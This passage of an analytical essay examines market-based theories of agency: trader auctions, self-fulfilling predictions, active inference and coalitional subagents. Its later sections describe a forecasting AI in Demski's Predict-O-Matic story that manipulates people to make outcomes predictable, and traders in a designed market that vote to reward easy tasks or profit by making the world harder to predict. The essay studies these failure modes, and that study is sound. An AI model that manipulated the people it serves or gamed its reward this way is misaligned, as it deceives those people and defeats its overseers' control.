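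Chang and colleagues use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This removes the usual reason to bid less than winning is worth. If winning is worth 10 to a trader and the best rival bid is 8, every bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, so bidding 9 instead of 10 saves nothing. Bidding 12 would change the result only if the best rival bid were between 10 and 12, and the trader would then pay more than winning is worth.

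Their main theorem is that the traders are in a Nash equilibrium when each one bids the total reward that the society can expect if that trader acts now and the society acts optimally afterwards. In a Nash equilibrium, no trader could do better by changing only its own strategy. With these bids, the winner at each step is always a trader whose action is best for the whole society.

The previous winner receives the highest bid, but the new winner pays only the second-highest, so the auction can create money. A trader could bid an enormous amount without having to pay it, and earlier traders would then profit from leading the system to that trader. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. To prevent it, they give every trader a clone that can perform the same action. At equilibrium, a trader and its clone bid the same amount, so the two highest bids are equal and the auction creates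 no extra money.

The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the traders will find it. Chang and colleagues give an example of a bad equilibrium with two traders, for whom winning is worth 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins and pays nothing. The second could win only by paying 100, so neither has a reason to change its bid, even though the trader who values winning less is in control. Chang and colleagues rely on clones to create competition while the traders are learning, but clones do not rule out this equilibrium in theory, since they could also bid 0.

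These traders learn from reward. In the experiments, each trader has a neural network that turns the current state into a range of likely bids and draws one at random. Chang and colleagues train each network on its own trader's utility with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes choices more likely when they have earned more than expected. The traders are indeed programs, but this training pushes each one to maximise its own utility, although Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite the work as an earlier example of traders that are not utility maximisers.

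One experiment shows how much the desire for profit affects the result. The society has 20 steps to move along a row of six positions and collect a reward of 0.8 at the far end. When winners paid their own bids and there were no clones, the traders learned to bid almost nothing, since a lower bid meant a higher profit, and the society failed to learn the best route. When clones competed for each action, bids rose and passed the value of the final reward back to the start. A Hayek trader that bids by a fixed formula would not have lowered its bids like this, so in this experiment the clones solve a problem that the traders' profit-seeking created.

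### Which design the objection hits harder

The homunculus objection applies more strongly to Chang and colleagues' design than to the Hayek machine or the deep market. During training, each trader's bids depend on the profit that similar bids have brought, and they change if those bids stop being profitable. That is enough for the goal version of the argument. Whether the search version applies is less clear, because a trained network produces a bid without comparing it with others, although training tries many bids over time and favours the better ones.

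Chang and colleagues also train single agents with the same learning method for comparison. That method explains how a system can come to pursue reward at all, with or without a market, and each trader already has this capacity.

Each trader only has to pursue profit from the current step, but the society of traders as a whole finds sequences of actions that bring reward much later. The market can therefore explain planning over time, but not where the pursuit of reward comes from.

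Some of Chang and colleagues' mathematics also applies to traders without aims. Before introducing equilibrium, they prove that if every trader bids the expected reward described above, the society acts optimally, whatever the reason for the bids. Only the next step, which explains why traders would bid this way, assumes that they want profit. A defender of the market theory would have to replace that step with a proof that selection by wealth among fixed-rule traders produces the right bids. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say this kind of result is still missing.

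### Simple bids from capable traders

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the Hayek machine that has a different problem. Each trader is a large language model with two written instructions, one for deciding whether to compete at the current step and one for choosing what to do if it wins. All the traders in a population share the same model.

When a new trader first competes, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid, so that it wins and gets a chance to act. The bid never changes after that. Each winner pays the previous winner, as in the bucket brigade, and the system replaces traders that go bankrupt. Since no trader chooses its bid, premise 2 is false.

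Qi and colleagues report that, in the best run, a population built on the model Llama 3.1 raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. The average across runs was 43.9 per cent, lower than the 51.9 per cent scored by a single agent using the same model without the traders' limits on answer length. On a set of financial questions, removing the auctions reduced performance, which suggests that the market contributed something. The populations so far have had only 10 to 17 traders, according to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*.

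The market does not explain how agency arises from simpler parts. A trader that can read a mathematics problem, judge whether it can help and write the next step of a solution already has most of the ability in question. The language model also writes the instructions for the traders that replace bankrupt ones, which makes it a capable agent "off stage" in Newell's sense. The objection to this design is that the traders need intelligence to act, not that they seek profit, since their bids need no intelligence.

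### Bidders that have to keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proves results about an action auction without assuming that the bidders optimise anything. In the paper, a bounded rational inductive agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each choice. For each decision, the bidders, called hypotheses, each recommend an option and promise a reward.

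A hypothesis bids the reward it promises or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a winner that bids 0.6 breaks even if the reward is 0.6 and loses 0.1 if the reward is 0.5. A hypothesis that keeps promising more than it earns loses the wealth it needs for later bids.

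All the hypotheses start with no money, so the agent gives them an allowance. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1 / (*n* × *i*²) in round *n*. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so one bad run cannot shut it out of the auctions forever. But the allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so bad hypotheses can win less and less often.

For example, an agent might choose in each round between a certain 0.6 and a gamble that pays the value of a very distant binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Nobody knows an efficient way to predict such digits, so the gamble pays about 0.5 on average. One hypothesis always recommends the gamble and promises 0.9. Another recommends the certain payment and promises 0.6. Once the second has saved 0.6, it can bid 0.6 in every round without losing money. The first has to bid more than 0.6 to win, and loses between 0.1 and 0.4 on average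 each time it wins.

If the gambling hypothesis is first on the list, its allowance totals about 7.5 over the first 1,000 rounds, enough for roughly 20 to 75 tests. Over a million rounds, the total is only about 14.4. The agent never completely stops testing the gamble, but it soon takes the certain 0.6 almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a definition of rationality with two requirements. First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent estimates, the agent can reject it only if it keeps testing the hypothesis and the total by which the rewards fall short of the predictions keeps growing.

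Suppose every decision includes an option that yields at least some amount of reward, and an efficient program can identify both the option and the amount. These requirements then guarantee that the agent's average reward will eventually be at least the average of those amounts. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises exactly that amount. Because the option always yields at least what was promised, the agent can reject the hypothesis only a limited number of times. After that, the agent's estimates are at least as high as the guaranteed amounts, and by the first requirement its average reward must eventually be at least as high as its average estimate.

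A hypothesis is just a sequence of recommendations and promises, like a trader in logical induction, which partly inspired the design. The proof doesn't assume that any hypothesis wants money, changes its bids or is in equilibrium with the others. It works because the list contains a suitable hypothesis and the agent tests it.

Another of their theorems resembles a mathematical version of the discharge defence. If the list contains every hypothesis computable within a given time limit, the agent must exceed that limit, as long as it keeps facing real choices on which its estimate is below 1. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. That hypothesis would keep promising more than the agent's estimate, but the agent would never test it because it would never choose what the hypothesis recommends. So no hypothesis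 on the list can do everything the agent does.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, and the agent considers only the reward from the current decision. It has no bucket brigade, so a hypothesis that recommends unlocking a door earns only the reward for unlocking it, if there is one, and nothing for the food behind it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a more complex auction covering several decisions could overcome this, but their theorems do not cover such an auction.

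## Markets that act on their own predictions

A designer can connect a forecasting market to behaviour without an auction by attaching a device that makes some of the market's forecasts come true. For example, a switch can turn a heater on when the price of "the heater will be on at noon" is high. No trader bids for control of the switch, and the contract pays out at noon like any other.

### Actions as self-fulfilling predictions

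A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because the system that makes it, or something connected to that system, acts on it. In his essay on agents as webs of beliefs, Ngo proposes that every action is a belief that comes true in this way, because an actuator, such as a muscle or motor, responds to it. Ngo contrasts this with the usual theory, in which an agent calculates how good each action would be and carries out the best one.

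He took the idea from Abram Demski's essay *FixDT*, which describes a robot whose motor runs whenever its credence (degree of belief) that the motor will run is above three-quarters. The robot doesn't need a list of possible actions, because its actions are whatever parts of the world respond to its probabilities. Demski compares his own fingers, which type what he expects them to type, with troops who go where their general expects them to go.

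Ngo thinks the theory explains why people procrastinate. To act, someone who has worked out the best thing to do must also expect to do it, and that expectation depends partly on habits, old fears and self-image. On this view, a former alcoholic who firmly thinks of himself as sober is using that belief to control what he drinks.

The traders in Ngo's account resemble concepts. Beliefs in a belief web have to be consistent with nearby beliefs, but not with all the agent's beliefs, and traders like those in logical induction enforce this local consistency. When the front half of a cat appears from behind a corner, a "cat" trader bets on what will appear next, which links the belief about the front half to the belief about what follows. Ngo considers this only a first step, because traders can bet on statements but not on other traders, whereas minds build concepts out of other concepts.

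The cat trader could follow a fixed rule, so premise 2, that traders choose their trades for profit, need not be true of it. The goal must then come from something else, and the obvious candidate is whatever determines the system's predictions about itself.

### Several accurate predictions

Accuracy alone often cannot determine this. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

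f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast p is accurate if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f. The fixed points here are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so the newspaper could accurately forecast either a probable panic or a probable calm.

Suppose the newspaper starts at 0.50 and keeps correcting its forecast to match the true probability. The first correction takes it to 0.476, and later ones take it down towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.70, the first correction takes it to 0.718, and it ends near 0.9. The middle fixed point, 0.6, is repulsive because corrections move any nearby forecast away from it, while the other two are attractive.

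So a process that only removes errors can end in calm or panic, depending on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues find this acceptable in an AI that is supposed to predict honestly without pursuing goals. They also show that a prediction market settles close to a fixed point if each trader has little influence on the price. This condition excludes traders rich enough to profit by changing the world. The market's forecasts would then come true, but nothing in it would favour calm over panic.

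A forecaster that chose its forecast to maximize its expected accuracy score would have a kind of preference. Under a common scoring rule, an accurate forecast *p* scores p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is 0.82 at both 0.1 and 0.9 but only 0.52 at 0.6. Among these accurate forecasts, it would avoid 0.6 because the outcome is harder to predict there, and it would be indifferent between calm and panic. It might not even choose an accurate forecast, since Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

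People face the same problem when they judge their own abilities. *On decision-prediction fixed points* describes one person who believes she is competent, works at improving and becomes competent, and another who believes she is incompetent, gives up and is also proved right. Neither can use evidence to choose which belief to start with.

### FixDT's utility function

Demski's essay describes a way to choose called FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory", a name he credits to Scott Garrabrant. The agent has a function that takes any set of probabilities and returns the probabilities that would hold if the agent believed them. The agent finds the sets of probabilities that the function leaves unchanged and adopts the one with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good an outcome is.

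If the newspaper assigns a utility of 1 to a calm week and 0 to a bank run, the three accurate forecasts have expected utilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so it publishes the forecast that gives a run a probability of 0.1. If its owner had bet against the bank, the utilities might be reversed, and the same method would choose the forecast of 0.9. The beliefs about how readers respond are the same in both cases, so the difference in behaviour comes entirely from the utility function.

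A market could supply the first part of this method. Demski points out that the functions can be mixed in proportion to weights, which he compares to traders' wealth. Suppose one function represents only the belief that event A has a probability of 1/5, and another represents only the belief that A and B always occur together. Whatever weights the two functions have, their mixture is self-consistent only when both events have a probability of 1/5. The market combines two partial beliefs into a more complete one.

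But the utility function and the comparison between fixed points remain outside the market, so FixDT doesn't show how trading could produce either a goal or the search for the best option. Ngo complains that it brings back the maximising step that treating actions as beliefs was supposed to remove. FixDT also requires the agent to find every self-consistent set of beliefs before it can act, which is a lot of work to leave outside the market.

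### Options the market never tries

Demski doubts that selection by wealth could replace the utility function by rewarding traders that find good fixed points. An example with a heater shows why. The heater comes on if the market price, which is the market's probability that the heater will come on, is above 0.75. Trader A uses this rule, so it forecasts 1 when the price is clearly above 0.75 and 0 when it is clearly below. Trader B always forecasts half the current price. The two traders have equal wealth, so the price must equal the average of their forecasts.

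The only price that works is 0, at which both traders forecast 0. A price of 1 is impossible, because A would forecast 1 and B would forecast 0.5, which average 0.75. The heater therefore stays off, both traders are right every day, and B never loses money for its false belief about what would happen at higher prices. A knows how to turn the heater on but can't profit from it.

Demski tentatively concludes that a market can learn attractive fixed points but not repulsive ones. Near an attractive fixed point, reality moves further in the direction the better-informed traders were pushing, so they make money. A market could therefore learn a terrible fixed point, like the panic at the bank, and fail to learn a wonderful one because it is repulsive.

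Demski considers having the actuator shift the market's probabilities towards better outcomes before acting on them, so that only good actions would be self-fulfilling. But the actuator would then have to know which outcomes are better, which would move the homunculus from the traders into the actuator. He remarks that such an actuator might as well make the whole decision.

The auction for bounded rational agents described earlier avoids part of this problem because it has to keep testing hypotheses that predict a higher reward than its own estimate. Demski says it may be the best remedy, but he doesn't propose a way to combine it with FixDT.

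### Goals as predictions in active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory that began with Karl Friston and others, offers another way to choose among self-fulfilling predictions. It treats a goal as a prediction that the system doesn't give up. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a research group on complex systems, gives the example of a man who predicts that he will soon be holding a cup of tea. His hand is empty at first, so he could either revise the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup. To pick it up, his brain infers where his muscles would be if he were holding the cup, and the muscles move to match.

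Kulveit says that such a system would by default just try to make its surroundings more predictable. The theory therefore adds predictions that experience cannot revise, called fixed priors, such as the prediction that the body will be at a healthy temperature. When the body gets cold, the prediction stays the same, and the resulting error persists until the person acts to warm up. Kulveit suggests that evolution fixed a few simple predictions like this and that people learn the rest. Someone who learns that people wear sweaters in cold weather comes to expect a sweater on himself, which makes him pick one up on the way out.

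The mathematical version keeps the goal separate from the agent's model of its world. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes an agent with such a model and a preference distribution, which gives high probabilities to the states the agent is supposed to reach. The agent predicts the results of each available plan and measures how far they are from its preferences. In the simplest case, with predicted probabilities *q* and preferred probabilities *p\**, this distance is the sum of q × ln(q / p\*) over all states.

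Suppose the preferred probability of a warm room is 0.9. The agent predicts a warm room with probability 0.95 if the heater is on and 0.2 if it is off. The distances are about 0.02 and 1.36. The full theory also gives plans credit for reducing uncertainty, but if both plans reduce it equally, turning the heater on becomes the more probable plan. Torresan and colleagues then have the agent take the action its plans make most probable. This agent generates options and compares them by a standard, so it searches.

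A designer can calculate the preferences from a utility function. *Active inference: demystified and compared* (2019) gives a formula in which each outcome's preferred probability is proportional to *e* to the power of its utility. If a warm room has a utility of 2 and a cold one has 0, the preferred probability of warmth is about 0.88. Some economic models of choice under limited information also produce a preference distribution. According to *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), these models and active inference have the same objective when the agent can observe the state of the world, although their preference distributions need not be equal.

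Preferences can therefore have the mathematical form of predictions, but they are goals because evidence doesn't revise them as it revises ordinary predictions. Torresan and colleagues tested four agents that differed only in their preference distributions on a navigation task. Agents given intermediate goals on the way to the final one performed better but learned less about how their environment worked. Torresan and colleagues add that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how the preferences should be specified. This is a substantial gap if the theory is meant to explain where goals come from.

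### The race example

Ngo tests the idea that a goal is a high credence, using the example of a runner who has a race next month. The runner gives herself a 25 per cent chance of training and a 12 per cent chance of winning. Her goal of winning is then a higher credence that she will win, which Ngo sets at 28 per cent for convenience. Her beliefs become consistent again if her credence in training rises to 75 per cent.

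The chances of winning with and without training must fit both sets of beliefs. If they are *a* and *b*, then

0.25a + 0.75b = 0.12

0.75a + 0.25b = 0.28

Adding the equations gives *a* + *b* = 0.40, and subtracting the first from the second gives *a* − *b* = 0.32, so *a* is 0.36 and *b* is 0.04. Only the prediction about her own behaviour has changed, not her beliefs about what training does. Because that prediction is self-fulfilling, she is now three times as likely to train.

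One of Ngo's two objections is that if the runner wants to win and has no reason not to train, she should train for certain. He calls the 75 per cent an artefact of her starting credence in training. That isn't quite right for the equations as they stand, because once *a* and *b* are known, a target of 0.28 requires a 75 per cent credence in training wherever she started. But if she reasons as Kulveit describes and asks how likely she is to have trained, given that she wins, Bayes' theorem also gives 0.25 × 0.36 / 0.12 = 0.75, and this figure does depend on her starting credence. A runner who wanted to win just as much but began at 5 per cent would reach only 32 per cent, and one who began at 50 per cent would reach 90.

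*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) makes the related point that active inference combines utilities and prior expectations into a single "desired prior", so a designer cannot optimise them separately. In the runner's case, a habit of not training then looks much like a weaker wish to win.

Ngo's other objection is that a high target forces her to believe something false. Even if she is certain to train, her chance of winning is only 0.36. If her goal fixes her credence in winning at 0.50, no amount of training makes her beliefs consistent, so she has to exaggerate what training can do or change some other belief. Kulveit treats a similar effect as support for active inference, because people do think wishfully. That may be a good defence of the theory as a description of people, but the exaggerated belief is still inaccurate.

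A target of exactly 0.36 would avoid both problems. But to set it, something would have to work out the best chance she could achieve, which is the maximisation Ngo wanted to avoid.

### Drives and anchors

Ngo therefore replaces fixed credences with forces. A drive pushes a credence upward without setting a target for it, evidence holds credences in place, and the web settles where the forces balance. The runner's drive pushes up her credence in winning. Evidence from past races holds the 0.36 and the 0.04 nearly still, but little holds her credence in training, since any value would come true, so it can rise almost to 1.

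Ngo gives no equations, but treating the evidence as a spring illustrates his idea. Suppose the drive has strength *d* and the evidence resists with a force of *k* per unit of stretch. Once the runner is certain to train, her estimate of her chance of winning settles at 0.36 + *d/k*. If *d/k* is 0.05, she believes her chance is 41 per cent. If it is 0.001, she believes it is 36.1 per cent, which is almost exactly right. She trains in both cases because, however weak the drive, nothing opposes the rise in her credence that she will train.

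This is why Ngo defines a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become arbitrarily small compared with the evidence. In that limit, the agent's goals determine its actions without distorting its beliefs. Ngo credits the original idea to the researcher Davidad.

The limit no longer guarantees that the runner trains if anything anchors her prediction about training. Her past behaviour is also evidence, and Ngo lists long-standing habits among the things that shape people's expectations of what they will do. If her record pulls her credence back towards 25 per cent, a tiny drive will barely move it. She might still improve gradually, since each extra training session would change the record.

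The bank is a harder case because its good and bad forecasts are far apart. Suppose the newspaper's forecast is at 0.9 and a drive lowers it by 0.01 at every correction. The forecast settles at about 0.87, where the readers' response cancels the drive. To get past 0.6 and reach the calm outcome, the drive has to lower the forecast by more than about 0.022 each time. A drive small enough to keep the forecast almost accurate is therefore too small to end the panic. FixDT would go straight to 0.1 because it compares all the fixed points.

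Ngo acknowledges this problem, saying that a belief web might get stuck in a poor equilibrium. He tentatively suggests that it could explore hypothetical situations without interference from its current beliefs. He presents the whole framework as an informal sketch and says the big open problem is to make its claims precise. He also admits that he has been loose about beliefs that refer to themselves, although every action in the theory depends on one.

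### Where the drive is

A drive alone is not goal-directed under the working definition, because it pushes in the same direction whatever happens. Suppose the runner injures her knee, and training would now reduce her chance of winning from 0.04 to 0.02. The same upward push on winning now lowers her credence in training, and she rests. Together, the drive and the web pursue winning and adjust to circumstances, without any component that lists the options and picks the best.

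The drives still determine which outcome she pursues. Suppose she also has a drive towards free evenings, which training would take away. If the drive to win has a strength of 2 and the other has a strength of 0.5, the push towards training is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, against 0.5 the other way, so she trains. Halving both drives doesn't change her choice, but halving only the first makes her stay at home. The relative strengths of the drives therefore work like a utility function, and Ngo suggests defining the agent's utility function by the choices it makes as all its drives shrink in proportion. His proposal answers the search version of the homunculus objection better than the goal version, because it might not need a component that compares options, but it starts with drives that already favour some outcomes over others.

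Ngo guesses that in people these drives are desires that evolution built in, which act on simple beliefs such as "I will feel pleasure tomorrow". A more complex goal, such as finishing a dissertation, exists in the web because the credence in finishing responds to drives elsewhere. The drives come from outside the web, so its trading and consistency rules do not explain them.

Demski ends his essay by suggesting that "the beliefs may actually have preferences". A designer could build the bias towards success into one of the market's components, but if that component is an ordinary trader, selection by wealth reduces its influence. Suppose a trader bets by the Kelly rule as though the runner had a 50 per cent chance of winning, while the price stays at the correct 0.36. The trader typically loses about 4 per cent of its wealth per race and has about 2 per cent of its original wealth left after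 100 races. It would need a subsidy to keep its influence, and the goal would then depend on whoever or whatever provided the money.

A trader could avoid these losses by betting only on self-fulfilling predictions. For example, it might buy "she will train" whenever training raises her chance of winning, and sell it otherwise. If she trains with the probability the market gives, contracts bought at 0.60 pay out 60 per cent of the time, and the trader breaks even on average. Its rule doesn't have to mention profit, so premise 2 is false of this trader. But the rule steers her towards winning, so the goal would be inside the trader.

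## Markets whose traders have goals of their own

The trader that buys "she will train" whenever training helps the runner has a goal in its rule, but it is still a very simple device. In some market theories, the traders are agents in a fuller sense. A theorist may assume this from the start to explain how several agents become one. Or the theorist may assume only betting rules, and traders that pursue goals may then be selected by wealth because pursuing goals is profitable.

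### Coalitional agency

Ngo openly assumes, in his theory of coalitional agency (2025), that the parts of an agent have goals of their own. He describes an agent as a group of subagents that cooperate and compete, each made up of smaller subagents. Marvin Minsky offered a similar picture in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo wants a theory that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries, and he thinks it has to include conflict inside the agent.

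He starts with a problem with merging agents. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and value every cake equally. By a standard theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if they merge into one rational agent, its utility has to be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose there are ten cakes, and the weights are 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob. Each cake is then worth 0.6 if Alice gets it and 0.4 if Bob does, so the merged agent gives her all ten. With equal weights it is indifferent between all divisions, so no weights make it prefer five each.

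A commenter replied that Alice and Bob don't need an equal division. If they value cake in this way, Alice should accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none the other half, so the merged agent could supply only whichever of them takes fewer resources to supply. Ngo accepted this for ideal bargainers, but answered that such a deal encourages both of them to lie about the resources needed, and that whoever ends up with no cake has a reason to break it.

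Ngo therefore expects subagents to agree on an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one that each member does best by following honestly. An example is two children sharing a cake by having one cut and the other choose. For a mind, he proposes a prediction market to settle what will happen, an auction (the one for bounded rational agents described earlier) to settle what to do, and a vote to settle what is valuable. Values need a vote because no later observation shows whether a value was right, so a contract on it could never pay out.

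Ngo discusses random ballot, a voting rule in which each voter's favourite wins with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each. One values outcome X at 1 and Y at 0, and the other has the opposite preferences. Both value a compromise, Z, at 0.7. Each has an expected value of 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.7 if both switch to Z. Ngo thinks that repeated bargains of this kind would build coalitions out of smaller coalitions, although he notes that subagents would also have a reason to start with extreme demands.

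The coalition in this example pursues Z, which neither member ranks first. The theory can thus explain how a whole comes to have an aim that none of its parts ranks first. It can't explain why the members value X, Y or Z at all, because their values are inputs to the vote.

One critic objected that if every agent consists of agents, the division never ends. Ngo replied that it ends in subagents with such narrow tasks that they hardly differ from rules of thumb. A subagent for picking up a cup might work for about a second, with a utility of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over. This passes the discharge test for ability, since a reflex could do the job. But the theory doesn't explain what makes knocking the cup over ten times as bad as success is good. The same critic noted that a chess program with a fixed scoring rule plans without any subagents. If so, agency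 can't consist in a coalition of subagents, though a coalition is one way to build an agent.

### When every member gains

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give part of the theory a mathematical form in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, and define an outcome's utility for that agent as the logarithm of its probability. They ask when several such agents all do better, by their own standards, as members of a group with one shared set of probabilities.

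The answer depends on how the group combines its members' probabilities. A linear pool takes their weighted average, as the Kelly market's price does. A logarithmic pool multiplies them instead. With two equally weighted members, it takes the square root of the product for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Take two members that both strongly favour an evening at home and disagree about the alternatives:

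| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |
| Cinema | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Concert | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| Each member's expected utility | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.360 | −0.417 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool, which shifts probability towards the outcome they agree on, and both lose from the linear one. Lee and colleagues prove that no linear pool can make some members better off without making others worse off. They compare linear pooling to picking one member at random as dictator, which can be very bad for the rest. With only two possible outcomes, even a logarithmic pool of two members with different probabilities must make one of them worse off.

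So a market whose price is an average of forecasts works well for predictors, but would make a poor coalition if the forecasts were also wishes. The model treats them as wishes, so a part that gives rain a probability of 0.9 counts as liking rain. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers train neural networks to maximise the log probability of the training data. This assumption makes the mathematics possible, but it also gives the parts preferences by definition.

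Some people doubt that minds have parts of this kind. In a discussion of layered agents, one commenter wrote that several agents are a very poor model of a human mind, and that the idea has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. A participant in another discussion was more sympathetic, and described groups of neurons in the cortex that form temporary voting blocks. These are informal impressions and don't settle the matter. But the sceptical commenter also said that talk of subagents is of little use, and that can be checked. An incentive-compatible procedure is useful only if the parts would otherwise lie, threaten or break agreements. If they are reflexes that always send the same signals, a simpler procedure would work just as well, and calling them agents adds nothing.

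### Betting, bidding, voting and merging

An earlier model of Ngo's combines the same three mechanisms in one economy, where any trader can bet on predictions, bid for control of actions and vote on values. Traders earn money by accurately predicting the system's sensory experience and by taking actions that lead to reward or raise the system's expected future value. They spend it on control of the next few actions, votes about which actions and states are valuable, and their own computation. Traders that perform similar computations can save money by merging. Ngo calls the model messy and doesn't yet know how merging would work.

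Voting lets the traders help set the payoff rule, which in the action auctions came from the environment or the designer. A trader that wants only money should then vote for whatever it can get paid for, since voting for anything else gives up income and should lose it influence over time. A commenter warned that a wealthy trader could vote to reward something very easy, do it, collect the reward and use the money to keep the rule in place.

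Ngo replied that this happens in people, for example when someone joins a cult and then looks for evidence that the cult is right, so a realistic model shouldn't rule it out. He also gave reasons why it need not be common:

- If a reward becomes easy to earn, other traders will notice and bid up the price of acting. The wealthy trader would have to reward something that only it can do.
- The voting rule could give diminishing returns. Under quadratic voting, *n* votes cost *n*² units, so a trader that spends 100 times as much gets only 10 times as many votes.
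- Other traders can still make money from predictions, whatever the rewards are.

The commenter was not fully persuaded, because a trader with most of the money could outbid everyone even for an easy task, and dislodging it might require giving money to other traders at random. The commenter also thought that real learning needs some reward that the traders can't vote on. Ngo suggested subsidising particular traders. A person's built-in concern with social status, for instance, might be a fairly stupid trader with a large allowance. This seems sensible, but it means some of the system's values come from whatever pays the allowance.

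Another commenter worried about the income from predictions. Suppose a trader wins control of a lamp and switches it on and off by a secret code. The other traders think the lamp is equally likely to be on or off next, so a contract on either outcome costs 0.50. The trader that knows the code buys only contracts that pay 1. As long as control of the lamp costs less than these profits, the trader grows rich by making the world harder for others to predict. In a reply about easy rewards, Ngo argued that the other traders would vote against a dark room where nothing happens, which a rich trader might prefer because it is easy to predict. They could vote against the flashing lamp too, but Ngo says this protection fails once one trader holds a large share of the wealth.

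### The Predict-O-Matic

The trader with the lamp needs control of an action, but a market can have this problem without any auction for control. Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* distinguishes several problems in the story. The forecasts shape events because people act on them. The system may also push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. And part of the system is "a large cluster of connections which thinks strategically". The learning algorithm keeps this cluster because its predictions are useful enough to make up for the errors it causes by manipulating people.

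The story also describes a prediction market in which people bet on events and then cause them, which can be profitable. If a trader spends 100 units on 200 Yes contracts at 0.50, and that is the true probability, it can expect to break even. If it can then raise the probability to 0.70 by spending another 10 units, its contracts are worth 140 units on average, and it can expect to gain 30.

Traders can gain more by influencing unlikely events. At a price of 0.05, the same 100 units buy 2,000 contracts. Raising the probability by the same 20 points, to 0.25, makes them worth 500 on average, so the expected gain is 390. (Both figures assume that the purchase itself doesn't move the price.) A market set up to reduce surprise therefore gives its largest rewards to traders that can cause surprising events. Laws against insider trading exist partly because the head of a company could otherwise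 bet against the company and then ruin it.

A trader doesn't need to plan to do this. It could follow a fixed rule such as "buy 200 Yes contracts, then spend 10 units on pulling the lever" and gain 30 a round on average without representing profit, the lever's effect or anything else. Selection by wealth depends only on how much money a trader makes, so it would promote this trader as readily as one that had worked out the scheme.

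The difference appears when the lever stops working. Suppose there are four levers, each of which works for 50 rounds in turn. A fixed rule tied to one lever gains 1,500 units while that lever works and loses 10 a round for the other 150 rounds, so it ends where it began. A planner finds the working lever at once and gains 5,000 units altogether, or 25 a round after spending 5 on the extra computation. Selection can thus favour a trader that searches for ways to bring about the outcome it has bet on, provided the world keeps changing. If it doesn't, the fixed rule does better because it avoids spending on the extra computation.

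### Optimists who help and pessimists who sabotage

Economists have studied the same incentive among human traders. Some companies run internal prediction markets on questions such as whether a project will finish on time, and the employees who trade are often the ones working on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) believe their paper, *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, is the first formal analysis of such a market.

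In their model, each trader has a prior belief about the project and some private information, dislikes risk, and chooses both how many contracts to hold and how hard to push the project toward success or failure. Each extra bit of pushing costs more than the last. They measure a push by how far it moves the log-odds of success, ln(π / (1 − π)), where π is a trader's probability that the project succeeds.

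They prove that a trader pushes towards success exactly when it holds more contracts on success than on failure. Optimists buy and help the project, while pessimists sell and sabotage it. For each trader, the strength of the push depends on the gap between its belief and the price:

marginal cost of the push = (π − p) / A

Here *p* is the price and *A* measures how much the trader dislikes risk. Suppose two traders both have *A* equal to 1, and a push of size *m* costs *m*²/2, so its marginal cost is *m*. In equilibrium, the optimist gives success a probability of 0.50 and the pessimist gives it 0.20. When traders are equally cautious, the price in this model is a logarithmic pool of their beliefs, in this case 1/3. The optimist therefore pushes up by about 0.167 and the pessimist pushes down by about 0.133.

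Most of the effort cancels out, and the net push of 0.033 raises the probability of success by less than one percentage point. The net push is upward because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability more near one half than near 0 or 1, so the optimist has more to gain. When success is more likely than not, the pessimist pushes harder. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that in their two-trader case manipulation never turns an expected failure into an expected success, or the reverse.

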